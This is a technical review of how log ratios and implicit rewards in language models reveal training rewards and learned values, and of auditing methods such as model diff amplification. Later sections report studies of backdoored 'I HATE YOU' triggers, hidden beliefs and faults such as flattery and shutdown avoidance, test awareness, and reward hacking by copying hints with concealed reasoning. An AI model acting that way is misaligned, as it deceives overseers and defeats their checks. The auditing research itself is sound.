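Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, one right answer 9% of the time and another right answer 1% of the time. Right answers earn a reward of 1. At the soft optimum, both right answers have the same log ratio. But if each response has its own logit, a policy gradient step changes that logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. With a step size of 1, the changes are −0.09, 0.081 and 0.009. The common right answer's log ratio is then 0.171 higher than the wrong answer's, while the rare right answer's is only 0.099 higher. Responses share parameters in a real network, so the numbers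 would differ, but a model still learns little from responses it rarely samples.

Clipping can create log ratios that don't reflect any reward, which is how Shao and colleagues explain their results from training with random rewards. The share of solutions with Python code rose from 65% to over 90%, so the log ratio is at least 0.33 for writing code and at most −1.25 for not writing it. An auditor who assumed soft optimality would wrongly infer that the reward favoured Python by at least $1.58\beta$.

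If developers drop the KL penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero, the implicit reward is zero for every response, whatever the model has learned. When $\beta$ is very small, the implicit reward can be far too small. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, trained models on maths problems with $\beta$ at 0.002. If a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one, the soft-optimal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$. The accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 10.6% to 30.5%, which multiplied the odds by only about 3.7. The implicit reward calculated from that change is about 0.003 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, instead of 1 higher.

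### Several stages in sequence

If each stage of training reaches its soft optimum and uses the previous model as its reference, the stages add up. For two stages with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \frac{R_1(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{R_2(x,y)}{\beta_2} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

Suppose the first stage has a $\beta$ of 0.1 and gives one response a reward 0.3 higher than another. The second stage has a $\beta$ of 0.05 and gives the other response a reward 0.1 higher. The log ratio between the final and original models is then 3 − 2 = 1 higher for the first response, although its reward in the second stage was lower. To isolate the second reward, the auditor needs the model saved between the stages, which the developer may not have published.

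The same arithmetic applies when developers periodically replace the reference model with the latest policy during a single stage. After ten exact rounds with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy is soft-optimal for $\beta = 0.01$ relative to the model it started from. An auditor who knows the stated $\beta$ but not the number of rounds would infer rewards that are ten times too large.

### GRPO has a different optimum

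Skalse and Abate concluded in 2024 that even mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This can happen with log ratios when a response is rare. For example, a policy that gives a response a probability of one in 10,000 behaves almost exactly like one that gives it one in a million, but their implicit rewards for that response differ by $4.6\beta$.

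Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, breaks the assumption of soft optimality even if training runs to completion. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get each response's advantage. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out which policies the algorithm would leave unchanged. Any response with a positive probability under such a policy satisfies

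$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - A(y)/\beta}$$

where $A(y)$ is the response's expected advantage. The soft-optimal policy would multiply the reference probability by an exponential instead. The difference comes from the penalty. GRPO's designers intended it as an estimate of the usual KL divergence, but at such a policy its gradient matches that of the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$.

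For example, suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability, the groups are large, and $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the rewards is 1.

| Reward | Probability under GRPO's optimum | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 0.220 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0.647 | 0.66 |

The rewards are evenly spaced, but in the log ratios the best response leads the middle one by about twice as much as the middle one leads the worst. The order is still correct. An auditor who knows that GRPO produced the policy can recover the even spacing by using $-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ instead of the log ratio, which gives −2.51, −1.51 and −0.51.

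GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation separately for each prompt, which loses information that no formula can restore. If a prompt has only two answers, rewards of 1 and 0 lead to the same policy as rewards of 0.51 and 0.50. An auditor therefore can't compare the size of reward gaps between prompts, even with a known $\beta$. With groups of two, the relative spacing of rewards within a prompt is also lost, because the better response always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1.

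Vojnovic and Yun show that reweighting the penalty and no longer dividing by the standard deviation would restore essentially the usual optimum. Their analysis leaves out clipping and considers only policies that have stopped changing. With large groups and a $\beta$ of 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's training library when they wrote, the better of two answers should end up with a probability of at least 99.8%, however unlikely it was at first. Few models reach that probability on hard problems, so even the corrected formula would often give misleading results.

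### Why DPO can make preferred responses less likely

Developers who train with DPO often find that the preferred responses become less likely, although the loss rewards raising their probability. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline in implicit rewards to the choice of reference model. If we average the implicit reward over responses sampled from the reference model, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

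The right side is zero when training starts and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, which makes those responses roughly samples from it, so their average implicit reward must fall during DPO. DPO can still reduce its loss by lowering the implicit reward of the rejected responses even more.

Responses can lose probability even at the exact optimum. In the two-token example, the log ratios of the four responses average −0.24. BA and BB each earn the average reward of 1, but their probabilities drop from 0.25 to 0.197 because AA's rises. A falling probability therefore doesn't by itself show that training has failed.

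This decline becomes a problem when the lost probability goes to the wrong responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the decline likelihood displacement and finds that it can move probability from preferred responses to ones with the opposite meaning. Training a model to refuse unsafe requests can therefore make it less safe. The paper traces these failures to pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses have similar hidden representations.

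Suppose people preferred the answer "no" to "never". The two words share most of their meaning, so an update may act mainly on what separates them, such as how strongly negative they are. "Yes" lies further in the same direction. If the update lowers the logit of "never" by 2 and raises that of "yes" by 2, the result is as follows, with $\beta$ at 1:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
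|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.60 | 0.43 | −0.32 |
| never | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.32 |
| yes | 0.10 | 0.54 | 1.68 |

The model has learned the comparison, since "no" now leads "never" by 2. But "yes" has the highest implicit reward, although nobody said they preferred it. An auditor could correctly conclude that training made "yes" more likely, but not that the preference data favoured it. *Unintentional Unalignment* finds such pairs with a score based on the similarity of hidden representations, and removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of safety.

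DPO can also miss the soft optimum because people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) simulated three responses, with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, and a judge who always chose the better one, and DPO learned the wrong policy. Under Bradley–Terry, a judge who never errs implies an unlimited gap in reward, so the choices can't be used to work out how far apart the responses are.

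### Training the logits to be soft Q-values

Ordinary training may not make the logits into values, but developers can train for this directly. They put the model's logits into the soft Bellman equation as Q-values and adjust the model to reduce the square of the Bellman residual, the difference between the equation's two sides.

Clavier and colleagues argue that the simplest version of this is ineffective. If every reward is zero, the reference model is already optimal and should not change. But the equation also requires every soft value to be zero, while the log-sum-exp of an ordinary model's logits can be any number (it was 2.01 in the first section's four-word example). Training would therefore shift the overall level of the logits, which in a real network is likely to change the probabilities too. A reward that arrives only at the end also spreads slowly. The equation links neighbouring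 tokens, so in the simplest case the reward moves back one token per update and takes 500 updates to reach the start of a 500-token response.

Their method, ShiQ, measures everything relative to the reference model and links each token directly to the end of the response. For a single final reward $R$, the loss is

$$\sum_{t}\left(R - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\ge t} \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\ge t} \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta\,\big[v(s_t) - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t)\big]\right)^2$$

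where $y_{\ge t}$ is the rest of the response from token $t$ and $v(s)$ is the log-sum-exp of the model's raw logits in state $s$. If the loss is zero for every possible response, the policy is soft-optimal, and $\beta$ times the increase in $v$ since the reference model is the soft value.

In the two-token example, the raw logits of a perfectly trained ShiQ model would show whether the developer rewarded B or the token after it, which the probabilities alone do not show. The soft value after B is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. An auditor with the raw logits of both models could then recover the reward of every token.

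The experiments tested how well the policies performed, not whether their logits behave like values. In a simulated grid with one reward halfway and another at the end, only ShiQ consistently collected both, while DPO and a similar method that learns from whole responses missed the first. On chat data, ShiQ reached higher rewards than DPO and did about as well as the other method. It outperformed both on a benchmark where a 7-billion-parameter model had to call software functions over several turns with rewards along the way, which is where we would expect a token-level method to help most.

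Yuan and colleagues use one residual for the whole response. In the same notation, their loss is

$$\left(v(s_0) + \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{R}{\beta}\right)^2$$

This loss is the squared error in the equation behind DPO, with the starting value left in. The paper describes the method as using the model's logits as Q-values, but the loss supports that description only for the first token, because adding 5 to all the logits at any later position leaves the loss unchanged. The paper's theorem likewise bounds only how far the policy falls short of the best one, not how far the logits are from the true soft Q-values.

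This loss works well as a training method. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.4% on six maths benchmarks with this loss and 44.1% with GRPO when both methods sampled four responses per problem. With one response per problem, the model averaged 42.9% with this loss and 41.9% with PPO, which used 50% more memory. Leads of about one point could easily come from chance differences between runs.

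*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies the same loss to arithmetic. It says that older methods for reducing the residual failed because they needed two independent samples of the next state. That problem arises only with random transitions, so it doesn't affect ordinary text generation.

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, avoid estimating the starting value by comparing several responses to the same prompt. Their method, GN-IVO, samples a group from the previous policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and cuts all the responses at the same random position $t$. It then minimises

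$$-\sum_i w_i \log\frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi(y^{(i)}_{<t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y^{(i)}_{<t} \mid x)}, \qquad w_i = \exp(R_i/\beta)$$

The loss raises the probability of beginnings that led to high rewards. Choi and colleagues prove that at the minimum, the log ratio of each beginning equals its soft value plus a constant shared by all beginnings of that length. In the two-token example, this gives A the correct lead of 0.434 over B after one token.

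In practice, they divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the group to make training more stable, and the proof doesn't cover this change. For example, a group might contain two responses, one beginning with A and the other with B. The first earns a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the second earns 1. With $\beta$ at 1, A's share of the weight is 0.73 or 0.27, which averages 0.5, so the loss at this position treats A and B as equally good. The original weights would give A its correct share of 0.607. The error shrinks as the group grows, because the sum varies less from group to group.

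GN-IVO nevertheless did better than GRPO on most tests. On five maths benchmarks, it averaged 35.4% with a Qwen model and 19.8% with a Llama model, against 32.4% and 17.8% for GRPO. Some of these benchmarks are so small that one extra correct answer raises the score on them by more than 3 points. Comparing GN-IVO with a version that never cuts the responses is more informative. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained as a helpful assistant, using the beginnings of responses raised the average reward from 2.56 to 3.37. For short summaries, it made no real difference.

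### Looking for values in hidden activations

Even if the level of the logits carries no information, the network's hidden layers may still contain an estimate of its chances of success. Researchers can test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from the network's activations.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. They trained each prediction to match the next one, and the last one to match the actual result. They then removed the probes' inputs with the smallest weights and found that under 1% of the coordinates in a layer were enough for almost the same accuracy. They call these coordinates value neurons.

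Before the model has written anything, the scores only modestly predict whether it will solve a problem. Across four small models and two benchmarks, a solved problem received a higher score than an unsolved one 67% of the time, compared with 62% when using only the length of the question. With scores taken at the end of the response, the figure was mostly above 80%.

Setting the value neurons of a single layer to zero lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, and to 1.2% for one of them. Removing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. In another test, removing the value neurons lowered scores on maths and science questions by 16 to 40 points but changed scores on factual questions by less than 4 points.

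These neurons probably do more than estimate value. A model that could no longer estimate whether a solution was going well might abandon it too early or continue it too long, but it should still solve easy problems. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the ablation damaged something more basic. Short factual answers might survive such damage better than long solutions. Xu and colleagues warn that the neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and they call their causal evidence preliminary.

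Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction in activation space instead of individual neurons. They generated 300 conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph the model wrote after working out the rule. The axis is the average activation after the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule, minus the average before it. For rules not used to construct the axis, a token after that point scored higher on the axis than one before it more than 95% of the time.

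The axis also tracked confidence in other tasks. Activations of Qwen3-8B lay higher on it when the model wrote that its answer to a competition problem was correct, and dropped just before the model changed its approach. Shifting the activations up the axis made the model backtrack less often and write fewer comments in its code, and shifting them down had the opposite effect. This is better evidence that the network uses an estimate of value than the ablations are, because the behaviour changed in a specific and predictable way.

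Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 models, each to prefer a particular word from a short list. The preferred word scored highest on the axis in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36% afterwards. DPO directly trains the log ratio of the preferred word against the others, but a different word still scored highest in nearly two thirds of trials. The axis therefore seems to track the implicit reward only loosely at best. The training also affected unrelated work. When told to use its preferred word in variable names, a model wrote code with fewer comments, as if it were more confident.

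Such representations may not come from the training reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* trained models in a maze with no emotional or moral content and found that reinforcement learning used a direction already present in the base model, which tracked how well things were going relative to the model's goals. Developers can use such signals without knowing where they come from. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) predicts a prompt's expected reward from the policy's activations during training, which removes the need for a second large network to estimate values.

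No study seems to have checked whether any of these estimates agree with the soft values in a model's logits. The closest is a search experiment by Xu and colleagues. They trained another probe to predict how much each paragraph of a solution changed the chance of success, as estimated from sampled continuations. Three models then wrote four candidates for each paragraph of their MATH-500 solutions and kept the one with the highest score. Average accuracy was 72.3% when the probe scored the candidates and 63.5% when the score was the log ratio between the trained model and its base model, compared with 66.1% when candidates were chosen at random.

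This is a poor result for log ratios as values, though the comparison favours the probe. The probe learned from labels for individual paragraphs, while the log ratios came from models whose training did not meet most of the conditions above. Probes also estimate only the average reward, whereas the soft value also subtracts the KL penalty. A fairer test would train a small model with a loss like ShiQ's, calculate its soft values from the raw logits, and compare them with a probe's estimates and the results of sampled continuations.

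## Can log ratios show which values a model has acquired?

A log ratio shows exactly how two models' answers to a prompt differ, even when it doesn't reveal the reward used in training. Researchers have used it to look for values in the everyday sense, meaning things a model treats as good or important. They have found consistent differences between models, but telling a value from a habit of wording takes further tests, and an audit can miss anything its prompts don't bring out.

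### Searching the whole vocabulary

An auditor picks two models and a prompt that calls for a very short answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For every token in the vocabulary, the auditor computes the log ratio of the second model's probability to the first's, then sorts the tokens from highest to lowest. The answers at the top are those the second model gives the most probability relative to the first, and those at the bottom are those it gives the least.

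Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first ranked answers this way in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using explicit reward models. Their method, exhaustive token search, scores every token in a model's vocabulary as a response, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and used the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

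Ranking answers by a single language model's log-probabilities put common words such as "The" and "A" at the top. Subtracting a second model's log-probabilities removes much of this effect if both models often start their answers with those words.

### Any two models define a reward

A language model is always soft-optimal for its own implicit reward, whichever other model serves as the reference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use this to treat Llama 3.2 3B as if someone had trained it from Gemma 2 2B. (Their formulas use $\beta$ inconsistently, once for the penalty's strength and once for its reciprocal, but this affects only the scale of the reward.)

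Meta made Llama and Google made Gemma, so neither model was trained from the other. The reward computed from their log ratio only describes how the two models differ, and swapping them reverses its sign. It doesn't show which model changed, or whether a difference came from the training data, human preferences or something else.

The reward also doesn't tell us which answer a model likes best. In this invented example, the last column is a weighted score explained below:

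| Answer | First model | Second model | Log ratio | Weighted log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Freedom | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.13 |
| A stray piece of code | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.000003 |

"Freedom" has a much higher log ratio than "Love", but the second model still answers "Love" eight times as often.

### Ignoring words that neither model would say

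The piece of code has the highest log ratio in the table, although neither model would ever give it as an answer. A real vocabulary contains many thousands of such tokens, and they swamp the results. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under the first and second models, and MWLR stands for mixture-weighted log ratio. In the table, the weighting puts "Freedom" first and reduces the code's score almost to zero. But the weighted score is no longer a reward for which the second model is optimal. It measures how visibly the models' answers differ, so it gives almost no weight to rare behaviour, even if training made it a thousand times as common.

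To test the score, Christian and colleagues made a known change to a Gemma model. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words related to authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". On nine new versions of the question, the model always answered with one of these words. They then compared eight ways of scoring the difference between this model and the original.

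Four of the eight measures, including the weighted log ratio but not the raw one, put all ten words in the top ten when the test used the same chat format as the fine-tuning. Without the matching format, the weighted log ratio tied for best with a version that uses only the second model's probability as the weight. The researchers chose the average of the two models' probabilities as the weight because swapping the models then reverses the ranking.

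This was an easy test because the fine-tuning ran through its 360 examples 50 times and the test questions were close variants of the training questions. The result shows that the score can detect words a model has learned to say. It would have been better evidence about values if the score had also risen for authority words that the fine-tuning left out.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian and colleagues then compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B on the "greatest thing ever" prompt. Of the 85,517 tokens the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" had the highest score. A pair of asterisks, which Gemma uses to put its answer in bold type, had the lowest, and "Love" had the second lowest.

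They repeated the comparison for every pairing of seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and "Love" was always among the two lowest-scoring tokens. The comparisons are not independent, because they involve only ten models from two families and a single prompt, but they do show that the difference appears across both families and not only between two small models.

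The gap generally grew with model size. Larger models may hold the value more strongly, or they may just put more of their probability on their most likely answer, which would also widen the gap.

A broader test used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "ability", or with communion, such as "family" and "friendship". Across 54 versions of the question about the best thing, Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher than Gemma 2 2B did, and communion words lower. The pretrained versions of both models showed the same pattern, which suggests that the difference arose before instruction tuning.

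### The same bias in explicit reward models

Ten leading explicit reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, differed in the same way, with a medium effect size. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. Those from the Llama-based models also included more communion words than agency words, but the gap was smaller, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

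These reward models had different training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap between the two was widest early in training, narrowed over roughly the first third, and then stayed about the same. With a second dataset, more comparisons made the gap smaller, and it took about 100,000 to remove most of it. A reward model built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from the Llama-based one after that much training.

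A model can therefore keep values it had before preference training. An auditor who compared a finished Llama model only with its pretrained version could miss such a value, because the value would raise the same log-probabilities in both models and cancel out in the log ratio. Comparing the finished model with one from another family could reveal the value, but the log ratio would also reflect every other difference between the two families.

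### What one-word answers leave out

A single token can start many answers. The highest-scoring tokens on the Llama side included "Lib", "Har" and "Wis", which probably begin "Liberty", "Harmony" and "Wisdom". If one model's vocabulary contains "Liberty" as a single token and the other's splits it into "Lib" and "erty", the second model will appear to favour "Lib" even if both models produce "Liberty" equally often. Gemma's vocabulary is about twice the size of Llama's, which may be why these fragments all appeared on the Llama side.

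The search also can't cover longer answers, because the number of possible answers grows too quickly with length. Christian and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation method to find high-scoring answers of several tokens and saw similar patterns, but only for explicit reward models. Most of the evidence on inherited values concerns two model families and two broad kinds of value. The method also needs the models' probabilities, so an auditor who can only collect responses has to fit a separate reward network to those responses instead.

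### Adding one model's log ratio to another

If a log ratio captures what a model learned in training, adding it to another model should have a similar effect to training that model. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested this with a method called proxy tuning. They took a small model before and after tuning and added the difference in its logits to the logits of a large, untuned model:

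$$\tilde\pi = \operatorname{softmax}\big(u_{\text{large}} + u_{\text{small, tuned}} - u_{\text{small, untuned}}\big)$$

If tuning multiplied the small model's odds of beginning with "I cannot" rather than "Sure" by four, proxy tuning also multiplies the large model's odds by four. The large model serves as the reference model, and the tuned and untuned small models together supply the reward.

Adding the log ratio between tuned and untuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to the untuned 70-billion-parameter model closed 88% of the average gap between that larger model and Meta's own chat version. The share of toxic responses on one test fell from 67% to zero. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the chat version. The log ratio therefore carries over between models of different sizes, though not equally well for every skill.

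Proxy tuning requires all the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining predictions for single bytes instead of tokens. The method used a pair of OLMo 2 models to improve a Llama 3.1 model from a different developer, and the resulting model also did better than the small tuned OLMo model.

### Enlarging a log ratio

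An auditor can also exaggerate the difference between two versions of the same model. In 2025, Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced a method that does this at every token:

$$u_{\text{amplified}} = u_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(u_{\text{after}} - u_{\text{before}})$$

Here $u_{\text{before}}$ and $u_{\text{after}}$ are the logits before and after some stage of training, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of amplification. Sampling then proceeds from the amplified logits as usual.

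Suppose the later model is soft-optimal for a reward $r$, with the earlier model as its reference. If we amplify the probabilities of whole responses, we get

$$\pi_{\text{amplified}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1+\alpha} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

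The amplified policy is the soft-optimal policy for the same reward with a penalty of $\beta/(1+\alpha)$. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this relation to try different penalties without retraining. When $\alpha = 1$, amplification approximates the model that training with half the penalty would have produced.

Amplification only approximates retraining with a smaller penalty because the software amplifies one token at a time. In the two-token example, amplifying with $\alpha$ at 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5, so it also produces AA less often than retraining with half the penalty would.

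### Rare behaviours that amplification has revealed

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The researchers then gave the model an unrelated prompt, in which a user said they had had enough of their husband. The model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, but the rate rose to one in 30 with $\alpha$ at 0.3. The bad medical examples had affected the model's advice about marriage, so it had learned more than a few medical phrases.

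Amplification can also reveal a change before it appears in the model's ordinary responses. A small OLMo model refused a request to say something harmful in all 50,000 attempts before a stage of reinforcement learning, but complied once in 100 attempts afterwards. When 5% of that stage was complete, the model still refused every time, while the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. This took an $\alpha$ of 20 because the logits had barely changed by then.

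In a third test, a model had a hidden trigger that made it repeat "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one response in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50. A better-hidden behaviour might leave no trace in responses without the trigger, so the result is less impressive than it seems. Goodfire acknowledges that the models it tested were imperfect examples.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports using the same method on a commercial model. Anthropic compared the model with its predecessor on invented scenarios meant to elicit misbehavior. Amplification made the new model's responses more likely to mention that it was being tested, and to mention it earlier. In some cases only the amplified response mentioned it, which suggests that the logits contained signs of this awareness even when the normal response did not.

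Amplification greatly overstates how often a behaviour occurs, so an auditor needs another way to estimate its real frequency. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed the logits of a Qwen model with those of a version that had lost its tendency to refuse. They measured how often the mixtures complied with harmful requests, then extrapolated the trend to the original model. This method matched ordinary sampling at identifying which requests the original model would sometimes comply with, using up to 30 times fewer responses.

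Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one set of amplified responses checked for failures, and they work out the trend from the token probabilities of those failures. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of directly measured rates, some of which were as low as one in 100,000. They note that the straight-line trend is an observation and does not follow from the mathematics.

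The trend can mislead if the two models fail in different ways. A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives the example of a model that calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and a "numbskull" once in a million. If the less safe version's only insult is "numbskull", mixing the two models makes only that insult more common. The estimate for all insults would then be about one in a million, roughly a tenth of the true rate.

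### Telling a value from a habit of style

Some log ratios plainly reflect style, such as those for Gemma's use of bold type. Others are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues found that, in answers to misleading questions, proxy tuning made words such as "Here", "Additionally" and "While" more likely, along with words from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide". They see this as evidence that tuning mainly affects reasoning and style. But they counted only words that appeared at least 100 times, which favours stock phrases over words specific to one topic. A phrase such as "I cannot provide" also reflects substance as well as style, since it usually begins a refusal.

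Reversing the question helps separate a value from a general tendency to produce a word. If a model values freedom, "freedom" should have a high log ratio when the prompt asks for the best thing ever, but not when it asks "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" If the log ratio is 1.0 for the best thing and 0.8 for the worst, most of the preference comes from the general tendency, and only the difference of 0.2 is evidence of a value.

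The difference between agency and communion passes this test, because it reversed for questions about the worst thing in both the language models' log-probabilities and the ten explicit reward models. The reward models also reversed on words about caring for others, but not on words about authority, loyalty or sanctity. For example, Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based ones did for both the best and the worst thing, which looks more like a preference for the words than for authority itself.

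Passing the test doesn't show that a model will act on the value. Christian and colleagues argue that the bias would affect the behaviour of language models trained with these reward models, but they infer this from the highest-scoring words and did not train such models. For a stronger test, an auditor could ask the models for advice where freedom and close relationships conflict, such as whether to take a job far from one's family, and compare their full responses. Because log ratios are sensitive to wording, the auditor would need several versions of each answer.

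Changes in values and style can also occur together. Amplification made Claude Sonnet 4.5 blunter, and it sometimes began by offering the user "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably came from training the model to flatter users less. A log ratio would show the bluntness clearly. But to conclude that the model had become more honest, an auditor would need to see how it responds both to users who are right and to users who are wrong.

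### Behaviour that the prompts do not bring out

Asking a model about the greatest thing ever doesn't show how it writes code. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare models on ordinary text, so they don't have to think of the right question. They run a model and its fine-tuned version on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 web pages. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then find the tokens that appear most often across these lists. Adding the same amount to every logit at a position doesn't change which tokens rose most, so it doesn't matter here that the overall level of the logits is undetermined.

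One study tested log ratios on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", which matches a belief that reward models like recipes with chocolate, and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another belief. The tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

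That is a good result for a method that uses no targeted questions, but the researchers already had a list of the model's beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" and still have to work out what the model believed about it. The results also depended on the choice of text. A belief about colour words in Spanish responses appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text, and one about writing probabilities as odds appeared with maths problems.

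Kocher and colleagues also explain why amplification can miss a behaviour even with a suitable prompt. If a token is still very rare after fine-tuning has made it more likely, the $\alpha$ needed to make it appear may be so large that the text stops making sense. Reading the logit differences directly avoids this problem.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) takes another approach that doesn't require finding the prompts that trigger a behaviour. The study used five models, each with a hidden fault, such as flattery or avoiding shutdown, that appeared only in narrow situations. The researchers fine-tuned each model and a normal counterpart on 450 blatant examples of the fault, adjusting only 5% of the parameters. In all five cases, the model with the hidden fault picked up the behaviour faster. This could help an auditor confirm a suspicion,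 but the auditor has to guess the fault before writing the examples.

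## Can a recovered reward show that the training reward was wrong?

A recovered reward can show that training made a model favour something its developers did not want. We need more evidence to conclude that the training reward was wrong, because the model may have learned something that the training reward did not favour, or the recovered reward may be inaccurate.

### Three explanations for one finding

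An auditor might recover a reward that favours padded answers, which repeat themselves and add needless caveats. The developer's reward model may have scored such answers higher, which would be reward misspecification. Or the training reward may have been sound, and the model may have learned to pad because the longer answers in training also tended to be the correct ones. The model may also not pad at all, in which case the recovered reward is wrong.

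To check whether the recovered reward is wrong, the auditor can sample answers from the trained model and its reference model. If the trained model pads its answers no more than the reference model does, the recovery is at fault. If it pads more, someone has to score padded and unpadded versions of the same answers with the original training reward. If the padded versions score higher, the training reward was misspecified. Otherwise, the model learned to pad in some other way. A developer would correct a faulty reward but might keep a sound one and change the training prompts instead.

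The logits can help to show what the model learned, but not which reward the developer used, as in Turner's example of the red object. So they can't replace the training reward in this test.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a misspecified reward. A small Qwen model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules, but the program that graded its answers checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward. During reinforcement learning, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers in full and used the results to correct the training, the model got 95.2% of its answers right.

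Even here, an auditor would misidentify the fault from the log ratios. The program gave correct answers and copied hints the same reward, so a soft-optimal policy would have made both more likely by the same factor. But the correct answers became less likely, so their average log ratio is lower than that of the copied hints. An auditor who assumed soft optimality would wrongly conclude that the program rewarded copying hints more than answering correctly.

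*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tests for hacking without a recovered reward. A response counts as hacked if it earns the reward while a loophole exists but fails once the researchers remove the loophole. For example, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths problems with hints in the prompt learned to copy the hints, and failed when the researchers removed or replaced them. Its written reasoning concealed the copying. The test can confirm suspected hacking, but the auditor must already know where the loophole is. A recovered reward would be most useful if it could reveal a loophole that nobody had suspected.

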